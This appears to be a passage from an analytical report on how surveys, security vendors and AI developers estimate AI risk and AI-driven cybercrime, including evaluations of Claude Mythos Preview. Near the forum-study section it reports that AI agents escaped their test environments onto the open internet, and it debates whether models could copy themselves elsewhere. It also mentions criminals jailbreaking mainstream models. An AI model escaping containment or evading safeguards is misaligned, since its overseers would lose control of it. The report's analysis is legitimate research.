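Wave 8 also suggests that gaps between groups can close quickly. It repeated a question from summer 2025 about how large AI's impact on society will be by 2040, on a scale where 8 is comparable to electricity and 9 to agriculture. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, which halved the gap. On a new question about when AI will complete software tasks that take a human expert eight hours, with an 80% success rate, superforecasters gave an earlier median date (2028) than experts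 (2030). If a group's lasting interests were tilting its answers, the differences between groups should be steadier than this.

### Safety researchers and everyone else

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, found the kind of gap between groups that LEAP didn't find. Field asked 111 AI experts how far they agreed with nine statements, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Average agreement that catastrophic risks from advanced AI are "generally overstated" was 1.57 among safety researchers, 3.27 among academics and 3.57 in industry.

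The average for safety researchers comes from very few people. Field reports that they make up 9.3% of the sample, which would be about 10 of 111 people, but their averages suggest there were only seven. All nine averages are whole numbers divided by seven (1.57 is 11/7 and 4.71 is 33/7), and no other group size up to 10 fits them. By the same reasoning, the averages for the other groups fit 14 people in industry and 55 academics.

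Even with a group of only seven, the difference of 1.70 points between safety researchers and academics is more than three times its standard error, assuming the spread of opinion within each group is about what it was in the whole sample. The difference of 0.30 between academics and industry is smaller than its standard error, so it could easily be chance. Field's survey therefore agrees with LEAP that academics and industry staff give similar answers. The group that stands out in Field's survey, safety researchers, is defined by what its members work on rather than who employs them. Respondents chose between "academic researcher", "industry engineer or researcher" and "AI safety researcher or professional", so a safety researcher at Anthropic would count as a safety researcher in Field's survey but as industry in LEAP. If a few people with strong views are spread across all four of LEAP's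 groups, comparing those groups will not reveal them.

The way respondents were recruited can account for the whole gap. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and about 10% replied. Most of the safety researchers came through the Cambridge ERA:AI Fellowship, an AI safety programme, and Field ran the survey during the fellowship. People rarely apply to such a programme unless they already think the risks are serious.

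Field prefers another explanation, that many sceptics don't know the safety literature. Of all the experts, 63% had at most heard of the term "instrumental convergence", the idea that advanced systems with very different goals would all tend to seek things like self-preservation. People who knew the term better were less likely to call the risks overstated, but the correlation was −0.23, which accounts for only about 5% of the variation in their answers. Causation could also run the other way, since people who worry about AI have a reason to read about it. Field tested persuasion directly by giving each respondent one of four short readings at random, three of them warnings about technology and one an ordinary news article, and opinions barely changed. A few pages are a weak test of what years of reading might do, but the result gives no sign that missing information divides the groups.

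In Field's results, industry respondents agreed least with the statement "safety work often slows important progress and wastes time", at 1.86, compared with 2.14 for safety researchers and 2.29 for academics. Commercial interest might be expected to make industry respondents agree more. With 14 and 7 people in the two smaller groups, the differences are too small to rank the groups, but they are enough to rule out a large difference in the expected direction.

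The two surveys also differ in how much room their questions leave for interpretation. A question about a FrontierMath score leaves little, but whether risks are "generally overstated" depends on whose statements the respondent has in mind. A researcher thinking of newspaper headlines can agree while a colleague thinking of technical papers disagrees, even if both would give the same probability of catastrophe. This fits the courtroom experiments, in which experts diverged most on the items that needed the most judgement. It doesn't prove that the wording explains the difference here, because the two surveys also asked different people.

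### What a panel of risk specialists reports

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study of 272 experts, run between September and November 2025. In a Delphi study, experts answer a survey in rounds, see one another's anonymous answers and may revise their own. These experts rated 24 kinds of AI risk for the following five years. On average, they put the chance of catastrophic harm from AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks at 21.0% (95% confidence interval 15.1% to 27.5%) if governments and organisations add no new safeguards, and at 12% with practical, cost-effective safeguards. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or a global collapse of democracy.

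The Delphi panel is much more worried than LEAP's. In wave 9, the LEAP experts' answers imply a 16% to 25% chance that an AI-driven event of any kind will kill 50 people or cost $100 billion by 2031. (The lower figure applies if the one-in-four chance they gave for 2031 assumes that such an event happens at some point.) The Delphi experts gave about the same probability to just one of 24 risk categories, with a death threshold 20,000 times higher. Part of the difference arises because Saeri and colleagues report averages, which a few very high answers can pull up, while LEAP reports medians. There were also more ways for an event to count as a catastrophe on the Delphi scale.

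How the experts were selected probably contributes as well. Saeri and colleagues recruited through their own database, referrals, professional networks and a form on which anyone could nominate themselves. They required experience or publications in AI risk. Experts rated only the risks they said they knew about, and 84 people rated weapons and cyberattacks. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who volunteer for such surveys may be unusually concerned, and that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than superforecasters do. In LEAP's ninth wave, though, the superforecasters gave a higher figure than the specialists for a major harm event.

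Of the 227 experts who gave their type of organisation, 102 worked at universities, 54 at other research organisations, 12 in government, 9 at companies developing the most advanced AI, 30 at other companies and 20 at other organisations. The paper gives no ratings by employer. The data are public, but we would learn little from splitting them this way because some groups are so small. If employers were spread evenly across the topics, about three of the 84 people who rated weapons and cyberattacks would work for a company developing the most advanced AI, and four or five for a government. First-round answers would be better to compare than final-round ones, because by the final round each expert had seen everybody else's ratings and reasons, which may have reduced the differences between groups.

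The panel's composition matters most for its view of who should act. The experts assigned most responsibility for AI risks to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. This is reasonable, since these groups make the design choices and write the rules. But frontier companies and governments together employed only 9% of the panel, while 69% worked at universities and other research organisations, so most of the experts were assigning responsibility to groups they didn't belong to. A panel with 100 developers and 100 officials would show whether each group accepts the responsibility or assigns it to the other.

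### What worries AI researchers most

Karanam, of University College London (UCL), describes a much larger survey, in which a UCL team asked more than 4,000 AI researchers, "What worries you most about AI?" The researchers worked in industry, academia and government across more than 90 countries, and the team sorted their open-ended answers by hand. Malicious use came first, at 10.6%, followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and jobs (7.1%). Existential risk came to 3.4%, and Karanam reports that this share was consistent between academia and industry.

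This finding rests on thousands of answers, so it is harder than Field's comparison to dismiss as a product of small groups, but it is narrow. Karanam compares employers only on existential risk, which so few people named that a group naming it 1.5 times as often as another would differ by less than two percentage points. The question also measures which risks people prioritize, not how likely they think those risks are. A researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 5% might still name fake news, because fake news is already here. The answers on misuse, which matter more for AI crime, are vague. Karanam notes that few respondents described a specific use, and explicit mentions of fraud came to only 0.9%.

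### Speaking for oneself and for a company

All these surveys ask people for their own opinions, whereas a security vendor's threat report or a developer's safety framework is an institutional publication that managers and lawyers approve first. A company's publications could be heavily biased even if its staff answer independent surveys without bias.

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Unmitigated?*, searched 539 annual reports and other public documents for any statement that recognised one of the 24 risks from the Delphi study. The documents came from the world's 100 largest listed companies and a random 100 of the next 900. Of the top 100, 32% acknowledged none of the risks. Across all 24 risks, there was no clear relationship between how severe the Delphi experts thought a risk was and how many companies mentioned it (rank correlation −0.16, confidence interval −0.54 to 0.28).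 AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks ranked high in both severity and mentions, with 35% of the top 100 mentioning them. But none of the 100 mentioned two risks that the experts put among the five most severe: the concentration of power in the hands of those who control AI, and the danger that competition will lead developers to release unsafe systems.

The 13 developers of general-purpose AI in the top 100 acknowledged 8.1 risks on average, compared with 2.9 for the top 100 as a whole. Eleven of the 13 acknowledged discrimination as a risk, but only two acknowledged misalignment, in which an AI system acts against its designers' or users' goals. The sample doesn't include OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies that write most about misalignment, because their shares weren't publicly traded when Saeri and colleagues drew it.

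Incentives could explain the companies' silence about power and racing, since a company gains little by announcing that its own success is a hazard to others. But candid reports could also omit these risks, because annual reports exist to tell investors what could hurt the company. The companies did mention a risk more often when the Delphi experts thought their sector was vulnerable to it. For the top 100, each extra point on the five-point vulnerability scale went with a 7.4-percentage-point rise in the share of companies that acknowledged the risk. Leaving a risk out of a report also isn't the same as estimating it at zero. And the Delphi panel may worry too much about risks of this kind, which could explain part of the mismatch.

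Most of the Delphi experts worked at universities and other research organisations, so the comparison doesn't show whether companies' documents differ from what their own employees believe. LEAP comes closer to showing this, because the industry employees it surveyed didn't share the fast timelines that the heads of AI companies announce in public. Even a survey that found no difference between vendors' analysts and academics wouldn't show whether the vendors' reports are biased.

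### Who paid for the surveys

The institutions behind the surveys have interests of their own. Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, supported LEAP together with Craig Falls. Such a funder might prefer alarming results, but LEAP's best-known finding is that experts expect slower progress than company leaders do. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for both the Delphi study and the company study. Saeri and colleagues say the bank reviewed the designs but had no influence on the data or the analysis. Two of the Delphi paper's nearly 190 authors work for the bank, and the panel rated finance among the sectors most vulnerable to AI risk, but two people could hardly have changed the result. Some of the companies in the company study also fund the MIT research group that carried it out. Karanam names no funder for the UCL survey.

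Field's is the only one of these surveys in which the funder and the respondents overlap substantially. The ERA Fellowship paid for the work and supplied most of the safety researchers, and Field's main explanation, that sceptics haven't read enough about AI safety, is one a safety programme would welcome. Field discloses the funding and the recruitment, and warns that people already interested in safety may have been more likely to respond. The fellowship could have widened the gap between the groups without influencing any answers, because it had already chosen most of the people in one of them.

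## How do security vendors and academic critics reach such different figures for AI-driven crime?

In 2025 Siegel and colleagues, from MIT and the vendor Safe Security, attributed 80.83% of some 2,800 ransomware incidents to gangs that use AI, but their calculation didn't measure the use of AI. The forum study by Hughes and colleagues found little sign that AI had changed criminal hacking. Its evidence is much better, but it covers less of the criminal world than its size suggests.

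### How the 80.83% came about

Siegel and colleagues do not describe a test for whether an individual attack involved AI. They listed 29 hacking groups that they believed used it, and eight ransomware gangs on that list accounted for every incident in the 80.83%. By this method, all 815 of LockBit's recorded attacks in 2024 would count as involving AI if one member had once used a chatbot to edit an email.

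Their own incident table shows where the percentage came from:

| Gang | Attacks in 2023 | Attacks in 2024 | Counted as AI-enabled |
|---|---|---|---|
| LockBit | 1,151 | 815 | Yes |
| RansomHub | 117 | 548 | Yes |
| Play | 344 | 340 | No |
| Akira | 250 | 314 | Yes |
| Medusa | 145 | 199 | No |
| BlackBasta | 223 | 189 | Yes |
| ALPHV | 346 | 155 | Yes |
| Cactus | 102 | 93 | Yes |
| DragonForce | 39 | 84 | Yes |
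| Funksec | 34 | 74 | Yes |
| Total | 2,751 | 2,811 | |

The paper gives 2,811 as the number of ransomware incidents recorded in 2023 and 2024. It is really the sum of these ten gangs' attacks in 2024 alone, and leaving out Play and Medusa produces the published figure:

$$\frac{2811 - 340 - 199}{2811} = \frac{2272}{2811} = 80.83\%$$

So 80.83% is the share of attacks by ten gangs that came from eight of them, and it leaves out every other ransomware gang. The paper also introduces the table as the top ten "AI-associated" gangs, but if all ten are AI-associated, the share would be 100%. The same calculation for 2023 gives 82.2%, so by this method AI's share fell slightly during what the paper calls a surge.

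The evidence for the labels is thin. For LockBit, RansomHub, ALPHV and BlackBasta, the footnotes cite general advisories from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, and the paper quotes nothing from them about AI. For Akira, the footnote cites a web page warning that the gang was about to launch AI-driven attacks in 2025, which is after the attacks in the count. Of the eight gangs, only Funksec has a cited source whose title describes AI use that had already happened. Counting Funksec alone would give 2.6%, which isn't a good estimate either but shows how much the result depends on the labels.

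Siegel and colleagues also count ordinary automation as AI. They give WannaCry and NotPetya, self-spreading programs from 2017, as examples of AI-powered attacks. They also say an older program called Emotet has "AI-like features" because it guesses weak passwords and looks for badly configured machines, but malware can do both without any machine learning. A definition this broad would cover nearly all modern ransomware.

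The claim also shifted from the gangs that use AI to the attacks themselves as it was repeated. The body of the paper attributes the incidents to "threat actors utilizing AI", but according to the summary, AI drives 80% of attacks. The trade outlet SecureWorld, covering the study in *When Ransomware Meets AI*, then described AI as "today's norm in ransomware attacks".

### Objections and withdrawal

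Kevin Beaumont, a security researcher who monitors many ransomware gangs, called the findings "almost complete nonsense". According to TechRadar, he objected that the paper described almost every major gang as using AI, which he said was both unsupported by evidence and untrue. He added that Emotet had not existed for years. Marcus Hutchins, another security expert, said he laughed at the title and then harder at the methodology.

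MIT Sloan, the university's business school, took the paper down and promised an update. It also gave its blog post about the findings a more neutral title, Techzine reported. An editor's note on Church's article on the school's website, *AI cyberattacks and three pillars for defense*, says the school removed references to the paper while its authors update it. No updated version seems to have appeared.

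Siegel replied that the paper's main points were these: AI use in ransomware is increasing, "we should find a way to measure it", and companies can prepare now. Siegel effectively conceded most of the criticism, because if nobody has yet found a way to measure AI use, the paper had no basis for giving a percentage with two decimal places or for saying that use was increasing.

Beaumont's two objections deserve different weights. Anyone can confirm the lack of evidence by reading the footnotes. The claim that the gangs did not use AI depends on Beaumont's private monitoring, which outsiders can't check, just as they can't check a vendor's. Someone who follows a gang's malware and public statements could easily miss a member using a chatbot to write phishing emails. Discrediting the 80.83% figure therefore doesn't show that the real share of AI-assisted ransomware attacks in 2024 was low, and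 that share remains unknown.

The commercial interest is easier to establish. One of the four authors co-founded Safe Security, and the paper recommends AI-driven risk quantification, citing a post on the company's website in support. Techzine reports that observers are also concerned that two MIT professors sit on Safe Security's board and that the company funds the collaboration. The paper's cover lists Safe Security as the employer of two authors, but its text mentions neither the board seats nor the funding. Techzine doesn't name the professors, and the cover doesn't list either MIT author as a professor, so the board members may have had no part in the work.

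All this is consistent with an incentive effect, but also with careless work by people who sincerely expected to find AI everywhere, and we can't tell from one paper which it was. A university published the inflated figure, and the two best-known objections came from people in the security field, so the dispute wasn't simply between vendors and academics.

### What the forum study found

Hughes and colleagues used CrimeBB, a Cambridge archive of more than 100 million posts and chat messages from over 15 years of underground discussion. They searched it for words such as "GPT", "Claude" and "vibe coding" (getting a chatbot to write a program and paying little attention to the code), then kept the 97,895 matching threads that began between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and December 2025. Software sorted these into topics. Two researchers analysed 3,203 threads closely, and one of them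 read more than 20,000 further discussions.

Of the 3,203 threads, the team chose 300 at random and another 300 from across the topics. A language model picked the other 2,603 as relevant to vibe coding. The model's picks alone would have given what the team calls a "wholly misleading" impression, because they concentrated on a small amount of discussion about coding and missed more common uses of AI. A vendor that collects only attacks with an obvious AI element would have the same problem, but no random sample to reveal it.

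Forum users were fascinated by "Dark AI", chatbots that sellers advertise as free of safeguards, but they mostly asked for free access or speculated about the future, and few described getting anything useful from them. The apparent developers of one well-known product wrote when they left the market that it was "nothing more than an unrestricted ChatGPT". Jailbreaks, tricks for getting round a mainstream model's safeguards, had become hard to find by late 2024 and usually worked for a week at most. Skilled programmers saved some time with AI, while novices did better with ready-made scripts. The team found no credible account of a language model discovering a new vulnerability or meaningfully improving malware.

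Hughes and colleagues explain this by how cybercrime works as a business. Most offenders already buy or copy their tools, so cheaper code saves them little. Administration, avoiding detection and getting the money out are harder than obtaining tools. RUSI's *Beyond the Hype*, a commentary from a British defence think tank, similarly argues from history that criminals usually innovate because someone has closed off a source of income, and seldom because of new technology alone.

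AI made more difference to fraud than to hacking. Forum users filled junk websites with AI text to earn advertising money, ran social media bots and worked on romance scams. One seller offered fake nude pictures of any woman for a dollar each. Hughes and colleagues found little disruption of hacking, which is a narrower claim than saying there is little AI crime. A count of every scheme on the same forums that involves a chatbot would be far higher.

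The team later extended its data to July 2026 and found that mass adoption of Claude for coding had begun in January, though the benefits still went mainly to people who could already program. This update is less thorough than the original study, because the team closely read 575 threads while the number matching its search had reached 175,290. If both samples cover the same forums, matching threads were appearing about four times as fast as before. Much of the increase could be idle talk, because a thread matches if it mentions AI even once, but the researchers still read a much smaller fraction of the discussion just as mass adoption began.

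### What the forums can't show

The study deliberately leaves out state hackers and serious organised crime. Hughes and colleagues expect new techniques to come from organisations with research money, such as state security services, and they note that almost all published cases of AI-assisted hacking involve states. By their reasoning, an open forum is one of the last places a technical breakthrough would appear. Their data also end before the rise in AI-assisted attacks that Britain's NCSC reported from September 2026.

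The team bases its argument partly on what forum members don't discuss. If AI were producing real gains for hackers, they reason, members would be selling tools and guides based on it, as they did with earlier innovations. This is sensible, but when discussion of AI-written articles peaked early and then declined, the team took the decline as a sign that the method had succeeded and people no longer needed to discuss it. People could be saying little about AI-written malware for the same reason. The team also acknowledges that the most effective users may prefer to keep quiet. Many users describe trying AI and being disappointed, and their accounts are stronger evidence because they don't depend on what people left unsaid.

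Collier and Thomas had also taken a side before the study began. They had co-written *Cybercrime is (often) boring*, and the new study finds that AI mostly helps with boring work. They could well have read ambiguous threads as support for that view, and the team says the results depend heavily on its interpretation. However, other academics can license the data and check that interpretation, which vendors seldom allow. And although the team calls its paper critical, it credits AI companies' safeguards with making large-scale abuse harder, a conclusion that suits the companies it criticises.

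The study is weakest on AI systems that escape control. Hughes and colleagues write that scenarios in which an AI breaks out of containment and seizes infrastructure "seem to be science fiction". They concede that a few unreleased models had escaped their test environments, but add that publicly available models had not shown this ability. *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* (Johnson, 2026) reports that by September 2026, agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all hacked their way onto the open internet within a few months. The distinction between unreleased and available models is fair but offers limited reassurance, since developers test models in order to release them. Escape from a test environment is therefore no longer fiction, although no one has shown an AI taking over infrastructure.

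Other sceptics in Johnson's article argue against the takeover scenario directly. Matt Tait, who used to work for the British intelligence agency GCHQ, says there is zero chance that Anthropic's best models could copy themselves and run elsewhere, because they need machines that exist almost only in data centres. This is a good argument against the idea that a model could spread like a virus, but it doesn't cover an agent that attacks outside systems while its model stays on the developer's own computers.

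### Which attacks vendors write up

Vendors investigate many more attacks than they publicise. In *A tale of two cybers*, Maschmeyer, Deibert and Lindsay tested whether commercial interests influence which attacks vendors report. Vendors publish free reports to advertise the private intelligence and protection they sell. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, then a researcher at the vendor Kaspersky, described the purpose in 2015 as a "PR-coup" that attracts customers and earns the industry's respect. Vendors are therefore more likely to report an attack if it involves a new technique, an important victim or a notorious attacker. Activists, journalists and charities can rarely afford the products, so the three scholars predicted that vendors would neglect attacks on these groups.

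One study collected 629 commercial reports from 2009 to 2018 and 71 from independent research centres. Of the commercial reports, 82 (13%) discussed a threat to civil society, and only 22 made it their main subject. Eight tracked the use of commercial spyware against particular targets, although by 2018 the Citizen Lab, a university research group, had detected such spyware's infrastructure in 51 countries. When vendors attributed an attack on civil society to a state, they named China, Russia or Iran 88% of the time. The independent centres attributed more operations to other governments, including Mexico, Ethiopia and Saudi Arabia, than to those three combined.

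The 13% doesn't prove neglect by itself, because nobody knows what share of all attacks hits civil society. Comparing the targets of a single attacker with the reports about it gives stronger evidence. In a phishing campaign that the Citizen Lab linked to APT28, a hacking group within Russian military intelligence, civil society made up 21% of the targets, just behind governments at 24%. The vendor SecureWorks found 36% in another of the group's campaigns. Yet only 15 of 57 commercial reports on APT28 (26%) mentioned civil society, and two gave it priority. The 26% is a share of reports, not of targets, and a report on a campaign with hundreds of targets should almost always mention a group that makes up a fifth of them.

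These critics also have a stake in the result. Deibert has co-written Citizen Lab reports, which supply much of the independent comparison, and a finding that vendors neglect civil society supports the case for groups like the Citizen Lab. The three scholars acknowledge that independent reporting has a selection bias towards civil society. But their inference requires only that vendors leave out some attacks they could report, and the independent reports show that they do.

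Their data end before chatbots, but the same selection would affect AI crime. Novel attacks are more likely to be written up, so attacks that use AI would make up a larger share of published cases than of actual attacks. Selection can also lead vendors to understate misuse. Hughes and colleagues consider harassment, especially of women, a more urgent AI problem than traditional cybercrime, but victims of harassment seldom buy corporate security services. Vendors' reports could therefore exaggerate AI's role in attacks on companies while missing much of its use against individuals.

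### How a few answers inflate a loss survey

Estimates of the money lost to cybercrime have a separate problem, which Dinei Florêncio and Cormac Herley set out in *Sex, Lies and Cyber-crime Surveys* (2011). A typical survey asks a sample of people how much they lost and scales the answers up to the population:

$$\hat{T} = \frac{N}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} x_i$$

Here $N$ is the population, $n$ is the sample size and $x_i$ is the loss that person $i$ reports. If a survey of 1,000 people represents 200 million adults, each respondent stands for 200,000 people. One person who wrongly reports losing $50,000 adds $10 billion to the national total.

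Most people in a survey of crime losses lost nothing and can't report less than that, so their mistakes can only raise the total. In many other surveys, errors partly cancel because some people guess too high and others too low. Large losses are also rare, so a survey may include only a few real ones, and the total then depends on whether those few people remembered correctly and understood the question. A vendor that sponsors such a survey has little reason to question a large total. Florêncio and Herley worked for Microsoft, which sells security software, so this argument for lower figures also came from inside the industry.

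This mechanism explains inflated estimates of dollar losses, but not inflated percentages. In the Semperis survey, where 84% of ransomware victims reported that attackers used AI, one wrong answer among 1,200 would change the result by less than a tenth of a percentage point. That figure is open to doubt because victims may not know whether attackers used AI. A fluent phishing email might come from a chatbot or from a criminal who writes well, and after two years of headlines about AI attacks, many victims will assume it came from a chatbot.

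### Vendors who play the threat down, academics who don't

Most victims in Proofpoint's ransomware survey thought AI had made the attack more effective. But in November 2026 Selena Larson, a principal threat researcher at the company, told a conference in Dublin that the idea of AI making attackers "better, faster and stronger" was "marketing nonsense". Coker (2026) reports her examples in *Hackers' Overreliance on AI Can Result in Weaker Cyber-Attacks*. Proofpoint often sees AI-written malware that doesn't run. The fraud group TA4903 used to send convincing emails impersonating US government bodies, but since it adopted AI, its messages often don't match their subject lines, and some are blank. Attackers also used language models to write code exploiting three browser flaws, but the code was so noisy that defenders could easily spot it.

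Both views come from Proofpoint, so its commercial interest can't explain the difference between them. They differ because the survey records victims' impressions, while Larson's team takes the malware apart. Larson's evidence has its own bias, because clumsy attacks are easier to catch and to recognise as the work of AI, whereas a good AI-written email looks like any other good email. Larson also accepts that AI has made campaigns faster and larger, and that attackers can now exploit known weaknesses more quickly, which matters a great deal to an organisation that is slow to install updates.

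Guerrero-Saade doesn't fit the prediction either. He once described vendor reports as publicity and is now a vice president at the vendor SentinelOne. In Johnson's article, he takes the escaped agents seriously but complains that people are using cybersecurity as "an excuse for these AI doomer arguments".

Academics are just as divided over whether AI will help attackers or defenders more. *AI Will Elevate Near-Term Cybersecurity Risks* (Galvin, 2026) summarises advice that the US National Academies, which are private scientific bodies, published in June. The advice's co-authors include researchers at the University of California, Santa Barbara, and Arizona State University. They expect AI to favour attackers in the near term because it reduces the time, expertise and effort an attack takes, but think defenders could later gain the advantage if governments and companies invest. In *The AI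 Revolution in Cyber Conflict*, Maschmeyer (2026) expects AI to help defenders more because it is good at detection and struggles with deception.

The National Academies' advice is compatible with the forum study if criminals are slow to use capabilities the models already have. The National Academies also warn that AI's cyber capabilities are developing faster than anyone can measure them, which is a reason to be cautious about low estimates as well as high ones.

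Most of the critics make claims about speed and evidence, and few think AI is harmless. Sean Lawson, a communication scholar, argued in 2013 that "cyber doom" scenarios mislead policymakers, partly because societies have usually coped with disasters better than such scenarios assume. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. They argue that people and organisations change more slowly, which will set the pace of AI's effects. They also call society's resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. Someone who accepts all this could still expect a great deal of AI crime, but later than the vendors' headlines suggest.

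## Do AI developers overstate or understate the danger of their own models?

Outsiders have tested several of Anthropic's claims about the danger of its Claude models, and its 2026 claims about their abilities have mostly held up. Its claims about how criminals and spies use the models are harder to check, because Anthropic holds the records. There are also signs that developers understate danger, mainly that of models they have not released. Nearly all of this evidence concerns Anthropic, so it may not apply to other developers.

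### Two readings of the same banned accounts

In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), who work at Anthropic, analysed 832 accounts that the company banned between March 2025 and March 2026 for using Claude for hacking. They chose accounts with enough detail to compare against MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' techniques. They found that the share of accounts at medium risk or above rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second.

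Two weeks earlier, Verizon, an American telecommunications company that also sells security services, had published a less alarming account of mostly the same people in its *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026). Anthropic had supplied 11 months of the data for the report.

| | Guru and colleagues | Verizon |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts | 832 | 793 |
| Period | 12 months | 11 months |
| Techniques per account (median) | 16 | 15 |
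| Emphasis on risk | Medium or above rose from 33% to 56% | Under 1% were high or critical |
| Emphasis on technique | The riskiest users had Claude help inside networks they had broken into | Under 2.5% of observations involved rare techniques |

Verizon called a technique rare if the catalogue listed at most one existing malicious program or hacking tool that used it. In the median case, 55 known programs already used the same technique. Verizon concluded that attackers were mostly using AI to speed up and scale techniques that defenders already know how to detect.

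Both readings can be true because they use different thresholds. Under 1% of 793 accounts is at most seven. Even if all seven were from the second half of the year, they would make up less than 2% of that half's accounts, so nearly everyone in Anthropic's 56% was at medium risk. The rise is almost entirely a shift from low to medium. This assumes that both companies used the same ratings, which isn't certain. Verizon lists the platform a person used among the signals behind Anthropic's rating, while Guru and colleagues describe a newly developed score and report that the platform made no difference to risk. Anthropic may have revised its method between the two publications.

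The way the score works also affects what "medium" means. It runs from 0 to 100 and adds up three parts:

$$R = P + C + I$$

Here $P$ is the person's threat profile, $C$ is the model's contribution to the harm requested and $I$ is the observed or potential impact. Traditional formulas multiply threat, vulnerability and impact, so the risk is zero if any of them is zero. Suppose someone with clear criminal intent gets Claude to write working malware, but investigators find no sign that anyone used it. Multiplying would give a score of zero, while adding would still count the intent and the model's help. Guru and colleagues chose addition so that defenders would notice such cases. They state that the scores measure how concerning a case is and do not predict whether an attack will succeed. A person can therefore be rated medium risk without having harmed anyone, so the 56% rated medium risk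 or above were not necessarily all carrying out serious attacks.

Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may have contributed to the rise in risk ratings. An additive score is probably sensitive to this, because each new piece of evidence about an account can add points. Guru and colleagues argue that behaviour also changed, because requests typical of someone already inside a network became more common. A technique for finding user accounts rose 8.9% and automated data theft rose 6.2%, while requests for help developing attack tools fell by 12%. But these changes are much smaller than the rise in risk ratings, and better detection of activity inside networks would produce the same pattern. Random error is a poor explanation for the 23-point rise, because the standard error would be between three and four points if the two halves of the year had similar numbers of accounts.

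Verizon could also compare the accounts with actual break-ins, which Anthropic could not do from its own records. Phishing made up 44% of the AI-assisted techniques for getting into a system, but in Verizon's breach data, phishing's share of the ways attackers got in had barely changed for several years. This suggests that AI was not making phishing much more successful against organisations, though Verizon can't measure fraud against individuals. Verizon was more worried about attacks on software flaws, which made up 32% of the AI-assisted techniques for getting in and had become the most common way into breached organisations, at 31%. Its breach data ended in October 2025, and it warned that its assessment of AI might be obsolete by publication.

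This comparison tests emphasis better than accuracy. Verizon relied on Anthropic's risk ratings and thanks Guru and Klein for their help, so its report can't independently confirm that Anthropic rated each account correctly. The comparison still counts against the simple prediction about vendors, since the company with security services to sell gave the calmer reading. Verizon's publicity was less calm than its report, which recommends "Refinement, not revolution". The press release, *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026), announces that AI is "fundamentally reshaping the cybersecurity industry". As with Proofpoint's survey and its own researcher, the difference within one company is about as large as the difference between companies.

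### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic said that its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found thousands of previously unknown software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Partly for this reason, it kept the model from the public and gave selected organisations access through Project Glasswing, a programme to find and fix flaws before attackers could use them. In *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) write for Anthropic that the company worried most about the model's ability to turn flaws into complete attacks, which they call a "step-change" over earlier models.

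Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported the results of its own tests in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. The model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level exercises in breaking into a target system to retrieve hidden text. No model could complete exercises at that level before April 2025. The institute also built a simulated company network in which an attack takes 32 steps, and estimated that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete the attack. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, in 3 of its 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model.

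These results support Anthropic's claim of a large advance, but three successes in ten attempts is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. The simulated network also had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. The institute concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it had access, but couldn't say whether the model could attack well-defended ones.

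The institute's first results probably understated the capabilities of the model Anthropic's partners were using. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, explains that Mythos had an early internal version and a stronger one that Anthropic gave its partners in April. Shah's *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (2026) reports that a newer version the institute tested in May finished the company network in 6 of 10 attempts and a second network, which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10. An outside assessor can arrive at a lower estimate than the developer simply because it tested a weaker version of the model.

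The same confusion contributed to the argument over whether Anthropic was exaggerating. Sceptics pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored about as well as Mythos Preview on several tests and had been released without causing a catastrophe. According to Epoch AI, some of these comparisons used the early version, and others used tests on which both models were already close to the maximum score. Epoch AI combined about fifteen tests into one index, which put the April version roughly 7 months ahead of the trend (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months) and GPT-5.5 about 3 months ahead (1 to 5). The index isn't fully independent, because many of the scores came from the developers' own publications, including scores on a set of tests that Anthropic created. But some of the largest gains were on AISI's simulated networks and on two newer tests, so Anthropic's own tests are unlikely to explain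 the whole result.

Epoch AI's index mostly measures the ability to exploit known flaws. Epoch AI considers the evidence on finding new ones much less clear. Among 21 notable organisations, the number of serious flaws on public record was 142% above its 2025 level in April 2026 and 262% above it in May. The new model's ability may explain only part of this rise, because Project Glasswing also came with up to $100 million in credits for using the model. People might have found many of the same flaws if they had spent that much searching with an older model.

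Two outside groups had evidence that Anthropic overstated the danger of Mythos Preview. The startup AISLE reported that even some small, freely available models could recognise several of the software flaws that Anthropic had showcased. Recognising a flaw is easier than finding it in millions of lines of code, so this weakens Anthropic's claim without refuting it. The maintainers of curl, one of the most heavily checked pieces of software in the world, had used several AI tools before they tried Mythos Preview. It found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms, and the lead maintainer saw no evidence that it found problems better than earlier tools had. But after so much checking, curl may have had few flaws left to find, so even a much better model could have looked ordinary.

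Other users were more impressed. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, considered the model as good as elite security researchers, though the model found no entirely new kinds of flaw. Palo Alto Networks said the newest models, including OpenAI's, had done a year's worth of security testing in under three weeks. Both companies were Anthropic's partners in Project Glasswing, and Palo Alto Networks sells protection against the attacks that such models make easier.

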